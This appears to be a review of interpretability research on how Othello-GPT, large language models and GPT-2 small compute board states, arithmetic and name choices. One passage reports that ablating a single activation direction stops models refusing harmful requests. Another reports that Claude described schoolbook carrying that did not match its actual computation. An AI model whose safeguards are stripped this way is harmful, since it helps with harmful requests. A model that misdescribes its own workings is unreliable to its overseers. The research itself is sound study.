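Each of the two steps could be a short procedure or a long list of special cases. Researchers investigated this in 2024 and concluded that Othello-GPT is most likely a bag of heuristics, meaning many narrow rules that each cover some inputs and whose combined outputs give the answer.

They used the board directions as a fixed point in the middle of the network. By measuring how strongly each neuron pushes the activity along those directions, they could see which squares it affects, and then trace what makes it active. One neuron in layer 1 (counting from 0) follows this rule:

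*If A4 was just played, and B4 and C4 are occupied, push B4, C4 and D4 towards "yours".*

Suppose Black has just played A4, so White's discs are now "mine" and Black's are "yours". If B4 and C4 were white and D4 was black, the move captured B4 and C4. All three squares are now black, and the rule is right. But if B4 was already black and C4 was white, nothing on this line flips. C4 is still "mine", and the rule pushes it the wrong way. The network then doesn't settle on the correct state until later layers. The rule doesn't check D4, presumably because D4 is a centre square and so is never empty.

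The researchers also found part of the circuit. Attention passes along whether B4 appears earlier in the list of moves, and if it doesn't, a neuron in layer 0 suppresses the one in layer 1. The rule does not generalise to lines elsewhere on the board. Over layers 0 to 4, the network's estimate for a square often goes up and down before it settles, as one would expect if many unreliable rules contributed to it.

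The rules for the second step are much cleaner. A move is legal if it has at least one of a fixed set of patterns, each a line of the opponent's discs that ends in one of the player's own. The researchers counted 1,036 such patterns and looked for neurons that are active exactly when one of a small group of them is present. They found 610 neurons with an F1 score above 0.99, where F1 penalises both misses and false alarms and equals 1 for a perfect detector. In layers 4 to 6, the neurons that scored above 0.99 and responded only to patterns for a single move covered 75.2% of the patterns. With a threshold of 0.9 and no single-move restriction, coverage was 90.6%. The true coverage may be higher, because the count reaches 1,036 only if it includes 76 patterns for the four centre squares, where nobody can ever play.

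Neurons may cover the patterns without explaining the network's predictions. Removing a pattern neuron in layers 3 to 6 lowered the probability of its move by only 1.5% on average, though the probabilities of other squares changed far less (0.03%). In the last layer, removing such neurons raised the probability by 15%, so there they suppress moves. The researchers said they could not rule out that the network learns a single succinct algorithm alongside the rules.

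A bag of heuristics would explain why the network makes mistakes, since the heuristics may combine to give the wrong answer in a rare position. Tests on random games may also underestimate how many such positions there are. *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model* (2026) tested 24 models of a board game against opponents that choose moves to expose errors. For most of the models, at least one opponent succeeded almost every time.

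### Later tests of the rules

Singh, Wen and colleagues (2025) automated the search for rules in *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT*. They predicted each neuron's activity with a decision tree, a branching series of up to four yes-or-no questions such as "is E2 yours?". In layer 5, the trees explained more than 70% of the variance for 913 of 2,048 neurons. When the researchers replaced such neurons with their trees throughout whole layers, the network still predicted legal moves well, whereas removing the neurons seriously impaired its predictions.

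A tree of depth four has at most 15 questions, each about one of 320 facts, and 16 possible outputs. At about eight bits per question or output, the tree takes roughly 250 bits, while the 512 weights leading into the neuron take about 16,000. All 913 trees together take around 230,000 bits. The list of trees is much shorter than the weights it replaces, but it is more than ten times as long as a 2,000-character program that plays by the rules, and it covers less than half of one layer. So a bag of heuristics can be compact in the sense used here and still be much longer than the shortest solution to the task.

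Singh and colleagues also tested whether the neurons do what their trees describe. A square can be legal because of a diagonal, for instance, or because of a row. They switched off the neurons whose trees respond to one pattern, then compared positions where only that pattern was present with positions where only the other was. For the 48 squares outside the central 4 × 4 block, the probability of the move fell below a hundredth of its original value in 7.7% of positions with the targeted pattern and 0.76% of positions with the other. The tenfold difference is good evidence that the trees identify the right neurons. But in roughly two thirds of the positions with the targeted pattern, the move kept more than a tenth of its probability, and the researchers conclude that they are missing other mechanisms.

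*Exploring how OthelloGPT computes its world model* (2025), by Jim Maar, describes how attention copies each square's colour from earlier moves, though Maar calls this account a rough approximation. He also proposed a set of rules by which neurons in the first step might work out which discs flip, but he tested it and found it was wrong. He considers this only mild evidence against individual neurons carrying out interpretable rules, because he tried just one specific set. I expect the second step to differ, because the clean pattern neurons belong to it.

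### Whether a long list can be a short algorithm

One reader of the 2024 report objected that any algorithm would look like a bag of heuristics once laid out in a network. The objection comes from circuit complexity, the study of what fixed arrangements of simple logical units can compute. When we add two binary numbers by hand, we work from right to left and carry. A circuit with only a few layers can't compute the carries one after another, so it computes them all at once. A carry enters a position if both digits are 1 somewhere to the right and every position in between has at least one 1. For 64-digit numbers, this takes 2,080 separate checks. Each looks like a narrow rule about a few digits, even though they all follow from the same general rule.

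The patterns for legal moves are similar. Each starts from any square and runs in one of eight directions, through one or more of the opponent's discs, to one of the player's own. There are 672 such patterns along rows and columns and 364 along diagonals, which add up to the 1,036. So finding hundreds of pattern neurons is no evidence against a compact algorithm for the second step, since a network that checks every square at the same time needs something like them.

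Circuit complexity has a precise version of this idea. A circuit accepts inputs of only one size, so an algorithm corresponds to a family of circuits, one for each size. If the circuits could differ arbitrarily, each could have the right answers built in, and the family could "solve" problems that no program can. Theorists therefore often require a family to be uniform, meaning that a single program can generate the circuit for any given size. The reader suggested that Othello-GPT's rules might be a crisp algorithm in this sense, if they have a short generating description.

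We can't apply the definition directly to Othello-GPT, because it is a single circuit for a single board size, and any single circuit belongs to some uniform family. We can still compare description lengths by asking whether there is a generator that, together with a list of exceptions, is much shorter than the list of rules.

For the first step, the network's depth is a more serious constraint. A move flips 2.2 discs on average, according to *When Generative Models Act as Simulators* (2026), and which discs it flips depends on all the earlier flips. The simple program handles this by replaying up to 60 moves in order. Othello-GPT can pass information through only eight layers, so it cannot do the same. Another reader pointed out that a component for working out flips would need its own earlier outputs as inputs, which a transformer cannot provide indefinitely. That reader doubted that a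 more algorithmic solution would fit into a network of this shape or be any simpler. If this is right, rules that are only probably correct may be close to the best the network can do, and the short program for the game would be the wrong thing to look for in the first step.

None of this shows that the network's own rules have a short generator. The sentence that generates the 1,036 patterns describes the game, whereas the network's rule about A4 is an approximation with errors that other neurons correct. A generator for the network's rules would have to produce that specific approximation, including its errors.

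The board's symmetry provides a way to test whether one template generates the rules. Rotating the board by half a turn leaves the game unchanged and moves A4, B4, C4 and D4 to H5, G5, F5 and E5. If there is one template, a neuron should respond when H5 has just been played and G5 and F5 are occupied, and it should make the corresponding mistakes. The failure to generalise to other lines is weaker evidence against a template than it seems, because shifting the rule changes its distance from the edge and the centre, which may affect an approximation. Nothing in the architecture makes the network reuse a rule on another square, so if the counterparts turned up across the board, the regularity must have come from training.

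In the replacement experiment, Singh and colleagues fitted every tree separately. A stronger test would generate all the trees from a few templates, put them into the network and measure how much accuracy remains. It would also check whether interventions on the generated rules have the same effects as interventions on the real neurons. Ideally, the generated rules would also predict which positions the network gets wrong. A further test could use the variant in *MetaOthello* (2026) in which only the two outermost discs of an enclosed line flip. This variant changes one line of the program, so a template should change in the same way for every part of the board.

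The closest existing evidence concerns how the network stores the board. The linear probes use 192 directions, one for each combination of square and state. In *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions*, Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg (2026) built these directions from shared parts, with a short list of numbers for each square, another for each state, and a fixed way of combining the two. This takes 56,582 numbers instead of 98,304 and reads the board with 99% accuracy, compared with 85% for a generic compression to the same size. Squares that are close on the board also get similar lists, more so than in control experiments without the network's activity. The 192 directions therefore share some structure, but the reduction is less than half. Lee and colleagues do not claim that the network uses this structure, and they leave open how it relates to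 the network's mechanisms, so the rules that compute the board could still be unrelated to one another.

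## Arithmetic in large language models

Unlike Othello-GPT, which learned only Othello, a large language model learns addition as a by-product of predicting text. Its method for adding must share the network with everything else the model can do. Three research groups have nevertheless described how such models add. One found a collection of narrow rules, another found rotation around circles, and a third found parallel paths, one for the answer's rough size and one for its last digit.

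All three groups studied models that answer without writing out any steps. A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In the models that the first two groups studied, every number up to several hundred is a single token. The prompt "226 − 68 =" therefore has four tokens, and the model has to produce 158 in one pass through its layers.

### Neurons that respond to numerical patterns

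In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (2024), Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues examined Llama3-8B, Llama3-70B, Pythia-6.9B and GPT-J, which have between 6 and 70 billion weights. They used interchange interventions to locate the parts important for arithmetic. In Llama3-8B, a few attention heads (the parallel components of an attention layer) copy the two numbers and the operator to the last position. Hidden layers in the second half of the network then compute the answer there. Linear probes could read the answer reliably from layer 16 of 32 onwards.

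Few neurons matter for arithmetic. Nikankin and colleagues kept the 200 most important neurons in each of 16 layers, about 1.5% of the total, and fixed the rest at their average values. The right answer's score stayed close to its original level. This leaves 3,200 neurons to explain for each operation.

Many of these neurons respond to patterns that a person can recognise. One neuron in layer 24 is active on subtraction problems whose answer lies between 150 and 180, and its output weights raise the scores of the numbers in that range. Other neurons respond when a number leaves a certain remainder on division, when its digits fit a template such as 1_2, or when the two numbers in the problem are equal. No single neuron can pick out 158, but many of them each raise its score slightly.

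An automatic procedure matched 91% of the 3,200 neurons to at least one such pattern. If a pattern covers k problems, the procedure takes the k problems on which the neuron is most active and requires 60% of them to fit. Broad patterns are easier to match by chance. "The first number is even" covers half of all problems, so a neuron unrelated to evenness would score about 50%. For a range of ten values out of 300, an unrelated neuron would score about 3%. The 91% is therefore good evidence for the narrow patterns but rather weak evidence for the broad ones.

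Nikankin and colleagues also switched off all the neurons of one type, which lowered accuracy on problems that fit that type's pattern by an average of 29 points from 95%, and lowered it less on other problems. Switching off neurons whose patterns matched a chosen problem reduced accuracy much more than switching off the same number of neurons with other patterns. If the model errs when too few rules apply, the problems it gets wrong should have fewer matching neurons, but they had more on average. The neurons did contribute slightly less to the right answer on those problems, which only partly explains the errors.

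Pythia-6.9B's developers published copies of the model from throughout its training, so the researchers could check whether the rules had replaced an earlier method. They examined checkpoints from step 23,000, the earliest with good arithmetic, to step 143,000. The rules accumulated gradually, and those that lasted to the end already accounted for an average of 79% of the rules' combined effect at each checkpoint. Switching off 25 matching neurons per layer brought accuracy close to zero at every stage, so it seems no other method could have produced correct answers on its own. In the small network for modular addition, by contrast, rotation replaced a memorised list.

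### Numbers on a helix

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, first examined how GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama3.1-8B represent numbers. They used all 10,000 sums of two whole numbers from 0 to 99. In GPT-J, the activity for a number is well described by its position on a line and on four circles, which repeat every 2, 5, 10 and 100 numbers. A line and a circle together make a helix. With four circles, the description of a number a has nine values: a itself, and the cosine and sine of 2πa/T for each period T.

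Kantamneni and Tegmark propose that the models add by rotation, as in the clock procedure for modular addition. For 36 + 59, the four circles would work as follows:

| Period | Position of 36 | Position of 59 | Position of the sum | Answers that fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 | odd numbers |
| 5 | 1 | 4 | 0 | multiples of 5 |
| 10 | 6 | 9 | 5 | numbers ending in 5 |
| 100 | 36 | 59 | 95 | 95 and 195 |

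As in modular addition, the extra circles widen the correct answer's margin over wrong ones. Under the same cosine scoring, 96 scores only 0.002 below 95 on the circle with period 100, and the circles with periods 10, 5 and 2 add 0.19, 0.69 and 2 to the gap. The line is still needed to tell 95 from 195, because they have the same position on every circle.

To test whether GPT-J uses the helix, the researchers ran the model on a sum with a different first number and replaced that number's activity with the activity for the original number, a. This raised the score of the right answer by 8.34. Using the fitted helix instead raised it by 7.21, or 86% as much. A generic compression to the same number of values raised it by 6.13 and a polynomial by 3.09, while a helix fitted to the numbers in shuffled order had no relevant effect. The helix is therefore a good description of the information about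 a number that the model uses in addition. It worked less well for integer division by 5, multiplication by 1.5 and solving x − a = 0, where the generic compression did better.

In GPT-J, attention heads mostly in layers 9 to 14 bring the helices for a and b to the last position. Layers 14 to 18 build a helix for a + b, and layers 19 to 27 turn it into an answer. Kantamneni and Tegmark also modelled the inputs of the most important 1% of neurons as waves in a, b and a + b with the same four periods. Replacing the real inputs with these fitted ones preserved about 75% of the performance.

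The evidence is weakest for the rotation itself. The model represents a and b as helices and produces a third helix for a + b, but Kantamneni and Tegmark could not isolate the intermediate step, where the model would have to multiply cosines and sines. They acknowledge that the clock could be "one method of an ensemble". The helix for a + b had less causal effect in Llama3.1-8B than in the other models, which they suspect is because Llama's hidden layers, unlike GPT-J's, can multiply two quantities directly.

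### How Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, traced the same sum through Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model that Anthropic released in 2024. They used an attribution graph, a diagram of which internal features influenced which others on one prompt. It shows two main paths from the numbers to the answer:

1. **Approximate size.** A feature for adding something near 57 activates another for adding something near 36 to something near 60. This one activates a feature for sums near 92.
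2. **Last digit.** A feature for adding a number that ends in 9 activates another for adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9. This one activates a feature for sums that end in 5.

The paths then combine to give 95, the number ending in 5 that is closest to the estimate of 92. This method works whenever the estimate is less than 5 away from the true sum. Rounding both numbers to the nearest ten would be too crude, since 40 + 60 = 100 is exactly halfway between 95 and 105.

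In the schoolbook method, we carry a 1 to the tens because 6 + 9 is 15. Neither path does this, since the estimate already includes the contribution of the last digits. When the researchers asked Claude how it had got the answer, however, its reply described adding the ones, carrying the 1 and then adding the tens. The attribution graph for its answer in that conversation contained the same features as before. Lindsey and colleagues explain that the model learned to give explanations by imitating those in its training text, but learned to add through a separate process. A model's description of its method is therefore poor evidence of the algorithm inside it, at least for sums it does in a single pass.

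Interventions support the view that the paths are separate. When Anthropic's researchers suppressed the features for a last digit of 6, the model answered 98, which keeps the original tens digit and ends in 8, like 9 + 9. By the same logic, suppressing the features for 9 should have given 92, since 6 + 6 ends in 2, but the model answered 91. The graph predicts the kind of change better than the exact result.

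The feature for 6 and 9 is also active in text that isn't an arithmetic exercise. In a reference to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, the model has to predict the year 1995. The journal's volume number equals the number of years since 1959, so the last two digits of the year are again 36 + 59. When the researchers replaced the feature for 6 and 9 with one for 9 and 9, the prediction changed to 1998. The same feature is active in a table of astronomical observations, where a start at minute 6 and a duration of about 39 minutes give an end at minute 45. The feature therefore behaves more like a reusable subroutine than a memory of particular sums.

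These results come from selected examples. Lindsey and colleagues say that their graphs give satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that the diagrams simplify what the model does.

### Whether the accounts conflict

A neuron's activity can follow a narrow rule while its inputs are waves, so the first two papers can both be right, although their titles seem to contradict each other. Both groups studied GPT-J and Pythia-6.9B, but Nikankin and colleagues described neurons by their activity, and Kantamneni and Tegmark described them by their inputs. Suppose a neuron adds cos(36° × (a − 6)) to cos(36° × (b − 9)) and is active only if the total exceeds 1.9. The total is 2 if a ends in 6 and b ends in 9. If either digit is different, the total is at most 1.81 and the neuron stays inactive. Its inputs come from two circles of period 10, as Kantamneni and Tegmark would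 expect, but its activity follows Lindsey and colleagues' rule for 6 and 9. Similarly, a neuron that detects a remainder can be one that is active only near the crest of a single wave. In modular addition, too, products of waves after the ReLU turned out to be compatible with sums of waves before it.

There is also a reason to expect a table of digit pairs. A neuron that adds up its inputs and applies a threshold can't detect "the sum is 5" in one step. Suppose it is active for 1 + 4 and for 2 + 3. The total input for these two cases is the same as for 1 + 3 and 2 + 4, because the same four numbers contribute. The neuron must then also be active for at least one of 1 + 3 and 2 + 4, although their sums are 4 and 6. The network needs an intermediate step, and neurons for particular pairs of digits provide one.

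The accounts still differ about how regular the rules are. If the table has an equally strong entry for each of the 100 pairs of digits, its combined output depends only on the last digit of a + b, and "rotate around a circle of ten" summarizes the table accurately. If some entries are missing or unusually strong, the summary omits those irregularities. The fitted inputs recovered about 75% of performance, which suggests that much of the computation is regular, but not all of it. Templates such as 1_2 are also hard to build from four waves. Nikankin and colleagues had already argued that earlier work on waves in language models gave only a partial view.

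Yan (2026), in *Post-Routing Arithmetic in Llama-3*, found another sign of regularity. After layer 16 of Llama-3-8B, the answer to a three-digit sum depends almost entirely on the last token position. Yan looked there for directions that change a single digit of the answer, such as turning 423 into 453. Directions learned from sums with one hundreds digit generally failed on sums with another, but applying a fitted rotation to the whole set of directions restored most of the effect. Random or mismatched rotations did not. The sets therefore have the same shape in different orientations. (The rotation relates one set of directions to another and does not add angles.) Researchers have not yet found comparable regularity in the rules Othello-GPT uses to flip discs.

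### Addition without the schoolbook method

Nikankin and colleagues use "without algorithms" to mean that the models use no single, robust procedure like the column addition that children learn. Their evidence supports this, but it doesn't follow that there is no algorithm. "Estimate the sum to within 5 and take the closest number with the right last digit" is a one-sentence algorithm that always gives the right answer if the estimate and the last digit are correct. *Addition in Four Movements* (2025) describes ordered stages across the layers of Llama-3-8B-Instruct and similarly concludes that the process is more than pattern matching, though not necessarily a human procedure.

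The schoolbook method would suit these models badly because it works from right to left, while a model that writes its answer one digit at a time starts on the left. The model needs the carry into the leftmost column before it has written any of the other digits.

Wen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *The Shape of Addition*, studied this situation in Qwen3-4B, a model from 2025, using 10,000 sums of three ten-digit numbers. They propose that at each position the model combines the sum of the digits in that column with a continuous quantity they call the carry potential. This is the total of all columns further right, measured in units of the current column:

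carry potential = (next column's sum)/10 + (following column's sum)/100 + …

For 123 + 392 + 136, the column sums are 5, 14 and 11. The carry potential for the hundreds is 14/10 + 11/100 = 1.51. Rounding down gives a carry of 1, so the first digit is 5 + 1 = 6, which matches the correct answer, 651. Slight noise in the model's estimate of the potential would not change the carry at 1.51, but it could turn 1.98 into 2.01 and make the digit one too high. The account therefore predicts that errors are mostly off by one and cluster where the potential is close to a whole number.

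Wen and colleagues found this pattern of errors. In the last layer, the model's activity also changes smoothly with the carry potential, and correct answers and errors occupy different regions. Much of this evidence comes from probes and two-dimensional maps, not interventions. A method that compares the column sum and carry potential read by probes corrected many wrong digits, so the model's activity contains the information even when the output is wrong. It is less certain that the network itself computes the digit this way. If it does, Qwen3-4B and Claude 3.5 Haiku would both get the carry from a rough estimate of size rather than passing it from column to column.

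### How long a list of rules may grow

A rough calculation shows how compact the list of heuristics is. Suppose each of the 3,200 addition neurons in Llama3-8B takes 30 bits to describe, of which about 12 choose among a few thousand patterns and the rest specify strengths. The four descriptions then compare as follows:

| Description of addition, for numbers from 0 to 300 | Approximate length in bits |
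|---|---|
| Weights of the 3,200 neurons | 600,000,000 |
| Table of all 90,601 answers | 800,000 |
| List of 3,200 rules | 100,000 |
| Program for column addition | 2,000 |

The list is thousands of times shorter than the weights, so it easily counts as compact if 30 bits per neuron are enough to reproduce the model's answers. Nobody has shown that they are. The removal experiments show that the neurons matter. A stronger test would replace the neurons with the rules, as researchers did with decision trees in Othello-GPT.

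The advantage may disappear for smaller numbers. In another model that Anthropic's researchers examined, 2,931 features are prominent in two-digit addition, which has only 10,000 possible problems. A list of that many features may be no shorter than the table of answers, especially if each feature needs a detailed description.

No particular number of rules separates a compact algorithm from memorisation, but we can ask how the list of rules grows as the numbers being added get longer. Each additional digit makes a table of answers a hundred times longer, while an addition program stays the same length. A list with separate rules for each column would grow by about the same amount with each digit. It would be longer than the program but would still capture most of the regularity of addition. A list that grew as fast as the table would amount to memorisation.

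In *Modular Arithmetic*, Baeumel, Gurgurov and colleagues (2025) provide some evidence for slow growth. They found separate groups of neurons for units, tens and hundreds, and could change the model's prediction at one position by intervening on the corresponding group. This held both for models that read a number as one token and for models that read it digit by digit. The digit-by-digit result matters because Nikankin and colleagues had studied only models that read a number as one token, and warned that single-digit tokens might lead to different conclusions.

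A list of rules could also grow because the model needs new ones for each way of asking a question. *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (Naganna, Sijan and Kalita, 2026) compared symbolic sums, Python code and word problems in three Llama-3 models with 1 to 8 billion weights. A core of neurons was important for all three formats, and these neurons mostly followed the same types of rule in each. When a model solved a problem in one format but not in another, copying these neurons' activity from the successful run into the failed one corrected more than 97% of the failures in addition and subtraction. The copied activity may already contain the right answer, so the overlap between the formats is better evidence that the model reuses its rules.

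### Larger and newer models

There is little evidence so far that larger models replace such rules with a more uniform procedure. The heuristics account held for Llama3-70B as well as for the smaller models. *Shattered Compositionality* (2026) trained small transformers on addition and increased their size from about 10 million to 100 million weights. The larger ones still learned the digits in the reverse of the order used in the human procedure, and so did Pythia-1B, which had already trained on ordinary text. These models are tiny by current standards, so the result is weak evidence about the largest ones.

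Outsiders cannot inspect the weights of commercial models, so evidence about them comes from their answers. *A model of errors in transformers* (2026) proposes a formula for how accuracy falls as a task gets longer, assuming that a model uses the same procedure at every length. For addition, the formula fitted Gemini Flash and DeepSeek but failed completely for Gemini Pro, whose errors were erratic. The paper suggests that Gemini Pro may use different algorithms for different lengths. If so, the more capable of the two Gemini models is less consistent in its method. Erratic errors could have other causes, though, and the formula doesn't identify any algorithm.

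In a follow-up test, the prompt told each model to split the numbers into digits, follow a fixed procedure and write down every intermediate result. It avoided the word "addition" to keep from triggering a method the model had already learned. All three models, including Gemini Pro, then fitted the formula. This result is relevant to models trained to reason at length before they answer. Nobody appears to have traced how these models add internally, but they can carry out the schoolbook method in their text, one column at a time, regardless of how they add in a single pass. The weights then only need to supply sums of single digits and keep track of the procedure, while the text holds the carries.

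## Single behaviours traced in language models

Some researchers have picked a single small behaviour of a language model, often a choice between two words, and tried to trace it from input to output. The best-known case uses unfinished sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". A reader expects the next word to be "Mary", the indirect object, so researchers call this task indirect-object identification.

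*Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) studied the task in GPT-2 small, a model with 12 layers of 12 attention heads each. On 100,000 such sentences, the model gave the right name a higher score than the other name 99.3% of the time. The right name's score was 3.56 higher on average, a gap that makes it about 35 times as probable as the other name.

### A circuit for choosing a name

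A simple rule solves the task: find the names in the sentence, discard any name that occurs twice, and output the one that remains. Wang and colleagues claim that 26 of the model's 144 attention heads carry out this rule.

They found the heads by working backwards from the output. To test a head, they ran the model on the original sentence but replaced the head's contribution with its value on a sentence with three unrelated names, which has no right answer. They let the replacement travel along one path only, for example straight to the output, so that effects through other heads didn't count. If the gap between the two names' scores shrank, the path mattered. They then looked for the heads that influence the ones they had already found, and repeated this until they reached the names in the sentence. The resulting circuit has seven types of head:

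| Type of head | What it does in the example |
|---|---|
| Duplicate-token heads | At the second "John", they attend to the first "John" and record its position |
| Previous-token heads | At "went", they record that the word before it was "John" |
| Induction heads | At the second "John", they attend to "went", which also reveals where the first "John" was |
| S-inhibition heads (4) | At the final "to", they pick up this information and steer the name movers away from "John" |
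| Name movers (3) | At the final "to", they attend to "Mary" and copy the name to the output |
| Negative name movers (2) | They lower the score of the name they attend to |
| Backup name movers (8) | They take over the copying if the name movers are removed |

(The S stands for "subject", which is John's role in the sentence.)

Wang and colleagues checked several of these roles separately. For the name movers, they simulated what each head would output if it attended entirely to a given name. That name was among the top five predictions more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head. For the S-inhibition heads, they found two signals, one for the name to avoid and one for its position. The position signal had the larger effect, so the model discards the repeated name mostly by its position in the sentence, which the simple rule does not specify.

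Other roles are less certain. Nobody knows why the model has heads that make the right answer less likely, though Wang and colleagues speculate that these heads limit the penalty when the model is wrong. The researchers also left out some checks on the duplicate-token and induction heads for lack of time.

### How much the circuit reproduces

Wang and colleagues tested the whole circuit by fixing all other heads at their average outputs. The gap between the two names' logits fell from 3.56 to 3.10, 87% of its original size. They call this measure faithfulness, but it compares only outputs. The evidence that the internal steps match comes from the experiments on individual paths.

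The explanation is compact, consisting of a one-sentence rule and a short list of roles, but the circuit isn't, because its 26 heads contain about five million weights. The explanation omits the hidden layers, which Wang and colleagues left running throughout. Removing any one hidden layer except the first did little harm, but removing all of them except the first made the model fail. Some of the computation therefore happens in parts the explanation doesn't describe.

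When Wang and colleagues removed all three name movers, the gap shrank by only 5% because, to their surprise, backup heads took over. This makes it hard to know when a circuit is complete. If a model contained two identical circuits and needed only one, either would reproduce the model's performance perfectly, and a researcher who had found one would have no reason to look for the other.

Wang and colleagues therefore proposed a stricter test, which removes the same heads from the circuit and the full model and compares the results. If the circuit contains everything the model uses, both should get worse by the same amount. This happened when the researchers removed random heads or all heads of one type. But when they searched for the most damaging combinations, the circuit and the model differed by up to 3.09, nearly as much as the original gap. These combinations usually mixed several types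 of head and made no obvious sense. A simpler circuit without the backup and negative heads failed the stricter test more easily, yet it came closer to the model's normal performance (within 0.1, compared with 0.46 for the full circuit). A circuit can evidently match the model's performance closely and still lack parts the model uses.

The explanation also led to a useful prediction. If the model rejects names that occur twice, mentioning Mary a second time should cause more errors. Wang and colleagues added a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" before John gives her something, and the model ranked the wrong name higher 23% of the time instead of 0.7%. An extra mention of John had no such effect. They acknowledge that someone could have found this weakness without the circuit. The model still chose correctly in 77% of cases, which the explanation doesn't account for, since both names now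 occur twice.

### Three heads or two

Wang and colleagues wanted to find every head that contributes, whereas He and colleagues asked how few heads are enough to carry the answer. They used pairs of prompts that differ only in whether John or Mary gives the drink, so the right answers differ too. They then made interchange interventions between the two prompts on the outputs of a few heads at the last word. They counted a set of heads as carrying the answer if the model switched to the other prompt's answer more than 90% of the time.

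They tested GPT-2 small and five models of the same architecture that differ from one another only in their random seed, which sets the initial weights and the order of the training data. For each model, they tried every single head, every one of the 10,296 pairs of heads, and every subset of the 14 most influential heads. The table shows how often the best set of each size switched the answer:

| Model | One head | Two heads | Three heads | Heads needed |
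|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 7% | 46.6% | 90.5% | 3 |
| Seed 21 | 42% | 96.3% | 99.7% | 2 |
| Seed 49 | 38% | 90.7% | 99.2% | 2 |
| Seed 81 | 48% | 97.5% | 99.9% | 2 |
| Seed 343 | 31% | 90.5% | 99.0% | 2 |
| Seed 777 | 29% | 95.6% | 99.7% | 2 |

The three heads in GPT-2 small are all S-inhibition heads from Wang and colleagues' circuit. This is good independent support for their account, in which these heads carry information about the repeated name to the last word. It also explains how three of the circuit's 26 heads can be enough, since the others are still running and the name movers respond to the altered signal.

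All six models are at least 98.9% accurate, so accuracy doesn't determine how many heads carry the answer. It didn't determine the number of units in the thirty parity networks either, which needed two, three or four. But we shouldn't read too much into the exact head counts. GPT-2 small differs from the other models in more than its seed, for example in how it scales attention. The counts also depend on the threshold. At 95%, two of the five seed models need three heads, and GPT-2 small seems to need four. One model's count at that threshold went from two to three and back during the second half of its training, although its best pair only moved between 93.7% and 96.3%. The difference between the best pairs is more substantial. The best pair reaches 46.6% in GPT-2 small and more than 90% in the seed models, so GPT-2 small clearly spreads the signal over more heads.

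In each of the five seed models, the best pair consists of one head in layer 8 and one in layer 9 or 10 (counting from 0), and no other pair passes the 90% threshold. Each model therefore has only one answer, whereas a network that computes exclusive-or has tens of thousands of explanations. But the answer only identifies where the information passes through at the last word.

### What a certificate establishes

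Researchers can test every pair of heads in GPT-2 small on a fixed set of prompts, but there are too many possible prompts to list. A researcher who tries many circuits on a sample of prompts and reports the best one tends to overstate how good it is. A study by He and colleagues measured this problem. When a claim about circuit size was false by half a percentage point, selecting the best circuit on 100 prompts appeared to confirm the claim 38% of the time, compared with 16% on 2,000 prompts.

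Their alternative is a certificate, a test with at most a 5% chance of accepting a false claim, no matter how long it runs. It works like a series of bets. Suppose the claim is that intervening on a set of heads switches the answer more than 90% of the time, and we expect a rate of 97%. Each success multiplies our stake by 0.97/0.90, or about 1.08, and each failure multiplies it by 0.03/0.10, or 0.3. We accept the claim if the stake reaches 20 times its starting value. If the true rate is 90% or less, the stake does not grow on average, and the chance that it ever gets that high is at most one in 20. If the true rate is 97%, it gets there after about 80 interventions. If the true rate is 91%, it takes about 5,000, even if we guessed that rate exactly. Since nobody knows the rate or the best set of heads in advance, the actual certificate averages over many such bets.

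He and colleagues tried this on seven models with 0.36 to 7.6 billion weights. The tasks were indirect-object identification, naming a country's capital, and simple multiple choice. Before testing, they wrote down each claim and the number of interventions they expected to need. They certified 220 of 223 claims about circuits, using between 32 and about 45,000 interventions for each, and the number was within the predicted range for 89% of them. The other three claims had a threshold of 98% and success rates between 98.04% and 98.10%, which were too close to the threshold to settle with 200,000 interventions, so these failures don't suggest that the claims were false.

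A certified claim has the form "some set of at most three heads carries the answer more than 90% of the time". Finding one such set is enough to establish it. Certifying that no smaller set would do is harder, because every smaller set must be shown to fail. He and colleagues could determine the exact number of heads needed in six of the 16 combinations of model and task. For naming capitals, a model with 1.5 billion weights needs exactly two heads, while a smaller and a larger model from the same family each need exactly three.

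As with the parity networks, sets other than the certified one may also work, and the certificate doesn't describe an algorithm. The certificates also apply only to prompts like those in the test, which He and colleagues generated from a few templates. Since the 5% risk applies to each claim separately, a few of the 220 claims could be false, though every certified set also passed a check on new prompts.

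He and colleagues tested refusal separately in five models. They certified all 30 claims that removing a single direction from a model's activity stops it from refusing harmful requests, or that adding one makes it refuse harmless ones. After the removal, models that had refused 65% to 91% of harmful requests refused at most 1.4%. This is strong evidence that refusal depends on something these directions carry, but it doesn't explain how the model recognises a harmful request. The test looked only for phrases such as "I cannot" at the start of the reply, so we can't conclude that the models gave competent help.

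### Many circuits for copying

Different circuits don't always mean that the model computes something in different ways, because the difference can also come from the method used to find them. Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, studied this in five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion weights. In their main task, the model sees a sequence of unrelated words, then some other words, then the beginning of the first sequence again. It has to copy the word that came next the first time.

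They made four versions of the task, with words that ranged from fairly rare to very common in the models' training data, and a fifth with a natural mixture. For each version, they ran an automated search called ACDC three times on different samples, which gave 75 circuits in total. ACDC goes through the connections between a model's components and deletes each one whose removal barely changes the output.

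The circuits looked very different. In the largest model, two circuits for words of different frequency shared on average 37% of their combined connections, compared with 39% for two circuits for words of the same frequency. Yet a circuit from one sample performed practically as well on test data from another sample in the same frequency band.

Redundancy can explain this. Suppose two connections carry the same signal and the model needs only one. The search deletes whichever it examines first, because the other still carries the signal, and then has to keep the other. A small change in the input can reverse which connection is deleted, so the two searches return different circuits for the same model.

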